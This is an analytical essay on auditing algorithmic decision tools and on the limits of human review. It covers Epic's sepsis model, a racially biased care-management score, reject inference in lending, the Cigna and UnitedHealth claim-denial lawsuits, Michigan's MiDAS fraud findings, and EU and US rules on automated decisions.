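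The model's measured accuracy also depends on which scores are counted. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults. Septic patients scored higher than patients without sepsis 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole stay. The figure fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only those from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent accuracy therefore came from tests and treatments that doctors ordered because they already suspected sepsis.

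### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that each hospital trains this version on its own patients' records. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues compared the old and new versions on the same patients at four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new one. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 7% to 14% of the old version's flags were correct, compared with 13% to 26% of the new version's. With the new version, clinicians would therefore need to evaluate four to eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, roughly half as many as with the old one.

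That counts sepsis at any later point in the stay. To catch one case that would develop within 12 hours, staff would still have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts. The new version gave useful warning of the cases it caught, typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. The study wasn't designed to find out whether the warning saved lives.

The results also leave out patients whom the model couldn't score in time. The model isn't reliable during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who became septic in that hour without one. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. At Michigan, which had the highest share, catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all cases.

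### What secrecy costs a hospital

The first Epic model was a logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum that any statistician could have read if Epic had published it. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, but outsiders couldn't inspect that work. According to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021), the 2021 researchers complained that the documents on the model's performance were confidential and had not been peer-reviewed.

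One likely fault was that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so its score could rise because a doctor had already begun treating an infection. A hospital with the formula could have spotted this in an afternoon. Researchers didn't have the formula, so they had to match tens of thousands of hospital stays with diagnoses to find out how badly the score performed.

Even with disclosure, hospitals would still have needed to validate the model locally. Outside studies of the first version found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals that examined why performance varied. Even with the second version, the score threshold that caught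 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold without testing it could miss many cases.

Validation takes a lot of time if people have to establish the ground truth. If a hospital with Michigan's 2021 results wanted clinicians to find 50 true cases among flagged patients and 50 among the rest, they would have to read about 410 flagged records and 920 unflagged ones. That would take over 220 hours at ten minutes per record. At a hospital like MetroHealth, where only about 1% of unflagged encounters involved sepsis, the unflagged records alone would take about 830 hours. Missed cases take much longer to find than false alarms, which helps explain why researchers rely on automatic definitions of sepsis despite their faults.

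Few hospitals seem to do this work thoroughly. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) reports that about a quarter of US hospitals used FDA-cleared AI imaging tools in 2022, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring. Sharing results would spread the work among hospitals. The Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, planned a registry where health systems would report local performance on common measures, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags*. A small hospital could then look for results from hospitals with similar patients before testing the software on its own.

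### A score that predicted spending instead of illness

An audit can also reveal that a system accurately predicts the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines commercial software that US health systems used to choose patients for care management, which gives extra help to people with complex illnesses. At the hospital studied, patients whose score from the software was above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. Those between the 55th and 97th percentiles were referred to their primary care doctor, who considered whether to enrol them.

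The researchers had the inputs, the scores and the patients' later health and costs, a combination outsiders rarely obtain for commercial software. They found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, with about 26% more chronic illnesses at the cut-off for automatic selection. The software did not use race as an input, but it predicted medical spending, which hospitals used as a measure of need. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care, so their scores were lower. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

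The score was a well-calibrated forecast of spending for both groups, so an auditor who compared it only with later spending would have passed it.

Doctors who reviewed single patients were even less likely to see the fault. Suppose a white patient with three chronic illnesses and a Black patient with four have the same score. A doctor could confirm every diagnosis and bill in both records and find no error. The difference between two patients could have many causes, and only a comparison of thousands shows that Black patients tend to be sicker than white patients with the same score. The doctors in the study corrected a small part of the disparity when they chose whom to enrol, but far less than a score trained to predict illness would have.

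Fixing the problem was much easier than finding it. The researchers worked with the manufacturer to build a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. This version reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

### Applicants whose repayment nobody sees

A lender's own records can't show whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) call this the selective labels problem. A score can look accurate on the loans a lender made even if it led the lender to refuse thousands of people who would have repaid.

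Medicine has a version of the problem too. The 2026 Epic study inferred infection from clinicians' orders, so it would count a septic patient whom nobody treated as not having sepsis, and would score a model that failed to flag her as correct.

Reject inference is the cheapest remedy, because it takes only an analyst's time. The lender uses the records of approved applicants to estimate how refused applicants with similar files would have behaved. But if an underwriter refused someone because of a fact missing from the data, such as news that her employer was closing, approved applicants with similar files are a poor guide. Hand and Henley argued in *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993) that the method is unreliable without further assumptions or information.

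A lender can get real evidence by randomly approving some applicants it would normally refuse. The invented lender automatically refuses 400 applicants a week. Suppose it approves five of these a week, or 260 a year, and 20% default. If a default costs £1,000 and a repaid loan earns £60, the experiment loses about £39,500 a year. Once the loans had ended, the lender would know the default rate to within about five percentage points, but 260 loans are too few to compare many kinds of applicant. The people who default are also harmed, because they are left with debt and a damaged credit record.

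A lender can estimate how many refused applicants would have repaid, without making extra loans, by comparing its underwriters. Suppose it assigns files at random to two of them. For every 100 files, the lenient one approves 80, of which seven default, and the strict one approves 60, of which three default. If the lenient underwriter would also have approved everyone the strict one did, the 20 additional borrowers account for four defaults, so 80% of the applicants refused only by the strict underwriter would have repaid.

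At these prices, the strict underwriter is still right from the lender's point of view. The lender loses money on any group in which more than 5.7% default, and 20% of these borrowers do. Most of the people she refuses would have repaid, but the lender can't tell which ones without better information. An audit can measure how many good borrowers a policy turns away, but someone still has to decide how many such refusals are acceptable.

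Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences in leniency to compare people with a model. They would start with the 80 loans that the lenient underwriter approved, let the model reject the 20 it ranks as riskiest, and count defaults among the other 60. Fewer than three defaults would mean that the model did better than the strict underwriter. The method needs many files, and they must be assigned to underwriters almost at random, which isn't the case if a lender sends difficult files to senior staff. It also provides no information about people whom even the lenient underwriter refuses, or whom the software refuses before anyone reads their files.

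### Whether validation can replace explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine should care more about whether a system works than about whether anyone can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before researchers understood how it worked, and treatments with convincing explanations have failed in trials. London therefore wants evidence that a system is accurate for a specific use, and wants hospitals to use it only for that.

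Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They recommend thorough validation because they think explanations such as heat maps can't reassure a doctor about one patient, though they think explanations can help developers and auditors look for faults across many cases. Jabbour's experiment with heat maps later gave their view some support. Evans (2026) also describes research with health professionals as inconclusive on whether explanations are clinically useful.

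London's comparison with drugs sets a higher standard than most medical AI has met. A drug trial measures what happens to patients who receive the drug, while an audit like the one in Michigan only compares predictions with diagnoses. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* reports on a study of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated only three for outcomes such as death or readmission. A hospital that accepted a device without explanations would therefore usually lack evidence of how it affects patients too.

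Accurate predictions can also be dangerous to act on. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier project in which a model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The records did show this, because hospitals sent such patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have killed some of them. Comparing predictions with past deaths would have confirmed the pattern. The researchers noticed the danger because they could read the model's rule, which supports Rudin's case for readable models.

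Even a well-chosen outcome measured on local patients can't show whether the decision about one person is correct. A nurse still has to examine each flagged patient, and someone still has to check the entry when an applicant's file includes another person's debt. London and Ghassemi argue persuasively about what should justify adopting a system, but their arguments don't remove the need for these checks.

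### Validators in banks and hospitals

Banks have long paid staff to audit their models. In the United States, the standard approach to these audits comes from SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011. It called for "effective challenge" from people who understood a model, were independent enough to criticise it and had enough influence to get it changed.

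Validation under SR 11-7 mainly involved assessing whether the model's design and data suited its purpose, monitoring the model in use, and comparing its forecasts with outcomes. Obermeyer's question of whether spending is a good stand-in for illness belongs to the assessment of design, because validators who only compared forecasts with bills would never raise it.

The guidance also treated overrides as evidence about the model. If staff often overrode the model, or their overrides consistently improved on it, it probably needed revision. Because some outcomes take years to appear, the guidance recommended early-warning measures. A lender might count missed first payments, for example. A bank that bought a model still had to validate it, even if the vendor withheld the code. The bank could change the inputs and see how the outputs responded, or compare the outputs with another model's.

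Auditing a credit-scoring model by its outcomes suits opaque scores well, because scarce experts can examine one model instead of thousands of files. But validators, like the managers who set cut-offs, see defaults and not wrongful refusals, so they have much less reason to check whether a score leads to too many refusals.

Hospitals' arrangements vary more. *Academic medical centers grapple with AI governance*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a study that found that some academic centres had explicit review procedures, while at others one person decided which models to use, without consistent requirements for evaluation. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that in 2024, 58.1% of US hospitals in a national sample monitored models after introducing them, and 47.4% did not evaluate their accuracy in use. Some of the monitoring therefore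 probably covers things like usage or technical faults, which wouldn't reveal that a model misses two-thirds of sepsis cases.

Clinicians may also have no regular way to report what they notice. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. This does not establish Yesil's conclusion that human oversight vanishes once the software goes live. A paper about introducing a system may leave out what the hospital arranged afterwards, and clinicians can keep checking individual outputs without a formal programme.

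Their reports would be especially useful when outcomes are late or incomplete. *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026) summarises a report by NIST, the US standards institute, which found no validated methods or agreed measures for monitoring AI in use and noted that reliable ground truth is often unavailable at scale. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* leaves open how hospitals should audit calibration when few outcomes are available. A nurse who notices that alerts keep firing for patients just back from surgery can tell the validators which 50 records to read first, even though she can't measure the model's accuracy.

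## Court cases, investigations and legal duties to review

An audit can measure how often a system is wrong without revealing anything about its reviewers. Lawsuits can provide that information, because a court can order a company to hand over staffing figures, productivity targets and internal emails. But much of what comes out is still one side's allegation, and neither of the insurance cases below has reached trial.

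### Cigna's batch refusals

Many US states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that medical directors at the health insurer Cigna were signing refusals without opening the patients' files. Cigna's software compared each claim with a list, called PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), of tests and the illnesses for which the company accepted them. If the test and the diagnosis didn't match, the software marked the claim for refusal. The medical directors signed these refusals in batches, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

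According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or 100 hours in all. At ten minutes a claim, they would have needed 50,000 hours, equivalent to about 150 doctors working full time for the two months.

Journalists reported these facts from documents and former employees, and no court has established them. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system speeds up payment for routine screenings and that its doctors do not reject claims without examining them, but it declined to explain further. The times also don't show how many refusals were wrong, since such a list could be right about most mismatches.

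At least one refusal was wrong. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. The second doctor's letter referred to van Terheyden's records, so access to the evidence didn't prevent the mistake.

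Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, said that refusing a claim the ordinary way, with a nurse and then a doctor reading it, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had paid many of the cheaper claims. In Catalini's terms, verification cost more than the budget for it. In a 2014 presentation, Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal, which is probably less than a proper check of each claim would have cost.

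So Cigna wasn't verifying these claims before it added them to PxDx either. The software shifted the cost of not checking from Cigna, which had been paying some claims it shouldn't have, to patients whose claims Cigna wrongly refused. The company expected only 5% of those patients to appeal.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their plan documents promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the software. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in March 2025. Its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) holds that the plan's wording does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At that stage, the court had to assume that the plaintiffs' account of PxDx was true. In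 its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

The same order shows how little patients can know about who or what denied their claims. The judge found that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including the one the case is named after, had never gone through PxDx. Cigna sends a particular letter after a PxDx denial, but its records contained no such letters for these three, and they had no evidence to the contrary.

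Two named plaintiffs remained by August 2026. On 30 October they asked the court to let them represent three million people, as Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. Written arguments on that request run until March 2027 under the timetable in the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which needed the court's approval.

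### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The second case concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people. Many patients leaving hospital need to stay in a skilled nursing facility, and the insurer decides whether to pay and for how long. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, an article in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth uses a tool called nH Predict, which compares a patient with about six million earlier ones to estimate how many days of care the patient should need. Families sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors to refuse care. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man with a broken leg and ankle. UnitedHealth stopped paying after about 19 days, and his family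 paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group says that doctors make the decisions and describes a two-stage review. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and similar professionals, can approve care but cannot refuse it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who review each patient's clinical information. The company describes nH Predict as a care-planning tool. The lawsuit may reveal how long a medical director spends on a case.

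The plaintiffs' case depends heavily on what happened before a file reached the doctor. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. The target would leave room to treat patients differently if it applied to the average stay, but almost none if it applied to each stay, because 1% of a 20-day stay is less than five hours.

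Both sides' accounts could be true. A coordinator with such a target has a reason to refer a patient when the predicted days run out, whatever the patient's condition. A doctor would then review every refusal, but the prediction would have determined which cases the doctor considered refusing. Reviewers who see only selected cases can't easily notice this, since each referral may look reasonable.

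In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to disclose much of the evidence needed to settle the question. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) covers how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, how the company's AI review board oversaw it, and how managers evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the tool's source code, rules or data. That seems a sensible limit for a case about the human check, because a manager's target is better evidence than the code of whether staff were free to disagree.

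The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and the tool nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth started using both at the same time, the increase can't be attributed to the tool alone. The judge left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. In the latest step, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) of 1 September let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts.

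### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency went back and checked its decisions, so an error rate is available, unlike in the insurance cases. In October 2013 the agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which looked for fraud by comparing what claimants and employers had reported. People accused of fraud had to repay their benefits, plus penalties of up to four times the amount.

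Claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, which reached a federal appeals court in 2019, said that MiDAS, Michigan's automated unemployment insurance system, spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter. Someone who worked for six weeks, lost the job and truthfully claimed benefits could therefore seem to be hiding wages. They said the system then sent a questionnaire to the person's online account, which many people had stopped checking, and treated silence as evidence of fraud. In most cases, by their account, no employee reviewed the finding before it took effect.

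The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 and announced the results in 2017.

| How the agency had reached the finding | Findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

News reports often quote 93%, which comes from an earlier batch of about 22,400 software-only findings.

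The error rate was about half as high when a person had been involved. The agency didn't assign cases to staff at random, so some of that difference may come from the cases themselves. For example, employees may have handled more of the claimants who replied and could explain themselves. An error rate of 44% is also terrible for a process with human review, and it fits the experiments on whether reviewers catch wrong outputs.

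Michigan could have afforded to review all 62,784 findings. At 20 minutes each, the reviews would have taken about 21,000 hours, or a year's work for a dozen people. The state later agreed to pay $20 million to settle one class action.

### Why publicised failures can't give a failure rate

Michigan's figures are rates because the agency rechecked uncontested decisions as well as contested ones. They still cover only accusations, so they don't show how much fraud MiDAS missed. Figures from lawsuits and news reports usually cover far less. The nH Predict complaint alleges a 90% error rate, which WSFL-TV's *UnitedHealth sued for allegedly using AI to deny elderly patients care* and many other reports repeated. HEALTH CARE un-covered explains that this is the share of appealed refusals that ended in the patient's favour, and the complaint says that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At that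 rate, about two of every 1,000 refusals are appealed, and the rest could be mostly right or mostly wrong.

Official data narrow the range, but not by much. The inspector general of the US health department examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 Medicare Advantage insurers in June 2024. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) reports that the insurers refused 12% of requests, that patients or their providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and that insurers reversed 95% of those. If u is the share of unappealed refusals that were wrong, and every reversal corrected an error, then

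$$\text{share of refusals that were wrong} = 0.18 \times 0.95 + 0.82\,u$$

The share of refusals that were wrong is 17% if every unappealed refusal was right and 99% if every one was wrong. The true figure probably lies well inside those limits, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But many patients in this position are too ill to appeal even a plainly wrong refusal. A reversal also doesn't always mean the first reviewer made a mistake, since the appeal may include records she never saw.

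The evidence supports HHS OIG's conclusion, which is only that insurers initially refused some patients care they needed. HHS OIG also found that naviHealth handled half of all the requests, refused 14% of those, and had 97% of its appealed refusals reversed. These figures can't settle the nH Predict lawsuit because they cover requests for admission, while Lokken's family complains about a stay that UnitedHealth cut short. The inspector general's summary also doesn't mention nH Predict.

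An insurer could estimate u by having independent doctors reread a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. A sample of 100 would give an estimate accurate to within about ten percentage points. Collecting more scandals would not help, because nobody knows how many similar systems work well or fail unnoticed.

### When a score counts as the decision

European courts have had to decide whether a human check exists. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them significantly. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but in most of these cases the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. A lender might hope to avoid the rule by having an employee sign each refusal, so that the decision no longer counts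 as solely automated.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice made it much harder for credit bureaus to argue that only the lender makes the decision. In case C-634/21, a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had reached the score, it explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation from either company, because the bureau would deny having decided anything and the lender wouldn't know how the score was produced.

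The court didn't set a threshold for when a lender "draws strongly" on a score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. By that standard, the invented lender's automatic refusals below a score of 40 are clearly automated decisions. The 300 files it refers to underwriters are harder to classify, because even if the underwriters agree with the score 95% of the time, they may have verified each file first. The ruling gives lenders a legal reason to keep evidence of that verification.

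In February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun and Bradstreet Austria*, the court decided what a person affected by an automated decision must be told. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A formula or a description of every step wouldn't be enough, because she couldn't understand it. A counterfactual reason, which explains how far different personal data would have changed the result, might be enough.

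Dun and Bradstreet had claimed trade secrecy. The court said that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests case by case. National law can't rule out access in advance. This division of work is sensible, since a specialist can examine the formula while the customer checks the facts about herself. But it gives authorities more cases to review, and it won't help many people if few specialists are available.

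### What the law asks of the reviewer

Both rulings protect the person affected by a decision but do little to help the underwriter or doctor who has to check it. To help these reviewers, a law would have to give them time, information, and the authority to disagree.

| Rule | Time for each review | Information for the reviewer | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | None set | Enough to interpret the output and know the system's limits | May disregard, reverse or stop the system |
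| US test for clinical software | None set, but software for urgent decisions fails the test | The basis of each recommendation | Assumes that the clinician decides |
| US credit law | None set; 30 days to notify the applicant | None required; the reasons go to the applicant | Requires no human reviewer |
| California SB 1120 | None set; deadlines for the decision | The patient's history and circumstances, and the treating clinician's recommendation | Only a clinician may refuse care as medically unnecessary |
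| Arizona HB 2175, as reported | None mentioned | None specified | A medical director must use independent judgement |

The EU AI Act treats credit scoring of individuals and much medical AI as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to build such systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Support could include enough time, but the Act sets no minimum time. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak protection, since the students in Lyell and Magrabi's experiment followed false alerts after being told to double-check them. These duties do not apply yet. According to a National Law Review article from July 2026, an amendment moved their start to 2 December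 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that makes recommendations to clinicians can be exempt from US regulation as a medical device if they can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. It must also meet other conditions, one of which excludes software that analyses medical images. The exemption gives vendors a financial reason to make their software less opaque. In its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, the FDA asks for a plain-language account of the software's logic, data and validation, even if the software is proprietary.

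This test comes closest to accounting for the time verification takes. The FDA reasons that a clinician making an urgent decision may be unable to review the basis for a recommendation, and its 2022 guidance listed sepsis-warning software as an example of a regulated device. But the test concerns what the product makes possible, so a tool can pass even if the hospital that buys it gives doctors 20 seconds per recommendation.

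The FDA relaxed its approach in January 2026 and now says it won't enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This spares doctors from reading padded lists of options, but it also leaves them with no alternatives to compare, which is the problem in Fok and Weld's example of a maze with three exits.

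US credit law doesn't require a human to check automated decisions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she didn't reach the lender's qualifying score isn't specific enough. In effect, the law leaves the applicant to review the decision herself. She can dispute a false entry if the notice names it, but this does little good if the credit bureau doesn't investigate, as the CFPB alleges of Experian. Regulation B doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it entitles her to less explanation than the EU court's ruling would.

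The CFPB applied this duty to algorithms in two circulars. In 2022, it said that a lender can't excuse vague reasons by pointing to the complexity of its model. In 2023, it said that a lender can't just tick the closest reason on the regulator's sample form if that doesn't reflect the real one. Such guidance may not last, since the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 and has since cut back its enforcement. The duty comes from the statute and the regulation, so it doesn't depend on the circulars.

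State insurance laws regulate reviewers most directly. California already required a competent licensed clinician to decide any refusal on medical grounds, and the plaintiffs suing Cigna rely on that rule. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, adds that an AI tool may not itself refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, or base its output solely on data about groups of patients. The clinician must consider the individual's history and circumstances. *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, an article by Knight produced by a healthcare software company, reports that Arizona's HB 2175, effective from July 2026, requires a medical director to review each refusal individually and not rely solely on someone else's recommendation.

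These provisions of the two laws set no minimum review time, but a requirement for individual review clearly rules out signing 50 refusals in ten seconds. It is less clear whether a doctor could spend 30 seconds on each. The laws also cover only refusals, so an insurer with too few doctors can comply by paying claims that nobody has checked, as Cigna used to do. The shortage then costs the insurer money, and patients get their care. State rules on reviewers might not help people with Medicare Advantage, because federal Medicare law blocked several of the Lokken plaintiffs' state-law claims.

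Atiku, writing about AI scribes, recommends that guidance define a reasonable check and protect time for it, but none of the rules in the table does both.

### Whether oversight rules do more harm than good

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that rules of this kind can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found that people generally can't do the checking the policies expect of them. He also found that because the policies assume they can, a government may adopt a faulty system it would otherwise have had to reject, then blame the employee who approved its output. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, makes a similar argument about newer US state rules and calls the result "procedural theater".

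Green would shift the burden of proof to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and produce evidence that its reviewers can do what the policy requires. The public could then examine the plan and reject it. Green wrote about governments, but his argument also applies to insurers. A regulator that accepts a doctor's signature on every refusal as a safeguard has less reason to check whether the refusals are right.

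The experiments support his first claim well for reviewers who can only reconsider the evidence they are given. The claim is weaker for reviewers who can phone an employer or examine a patient. His second claim is harder to test, because nobody can observe which systems a government would have rejected without a promise of human review. Michigan is an awkward example for his argument, since the agency let software make most of its fraud findings with no human involvement, and those findings had the highest error rate.

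The insurance lawsuits are also a reason to keep the rules, because a court can enforce a duty even when it is performed badly. The surviving claims against Cigna and UnitedHealth rest on the companies' promises that medical staff would make the decisions. If the plan documents had said that software might refuse a claim, the patients would have had much less to sue over, and UnitedHealth would probably not have to disclose how it evaluated and disciplined its reviewers.

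Regulators could keep the duty to review and still ask for some of the evidence that Green wants. An insurer could plant errors and count how many its reviewers catch, though it would have to prepare the errors carefully. A much easier first step is to divide the reviewers' working hours by the number of refusals they signed. For the refusals that ProPublica reported, the average is 1.2 seconds each, which a regulator could have calculated without reading any claims.
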